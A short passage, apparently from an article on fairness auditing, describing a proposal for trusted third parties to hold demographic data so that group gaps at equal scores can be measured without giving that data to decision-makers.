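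The alternative is to obtain records of people's actual group membership without giving them to the decision-maker. Xin and colleagues cite a British government proposal for trusted third parties that would hold demographic data and run the comparison. With these records, the third party could also calculate the gaps at equal scores, which no one can measure from names and addresses alone.
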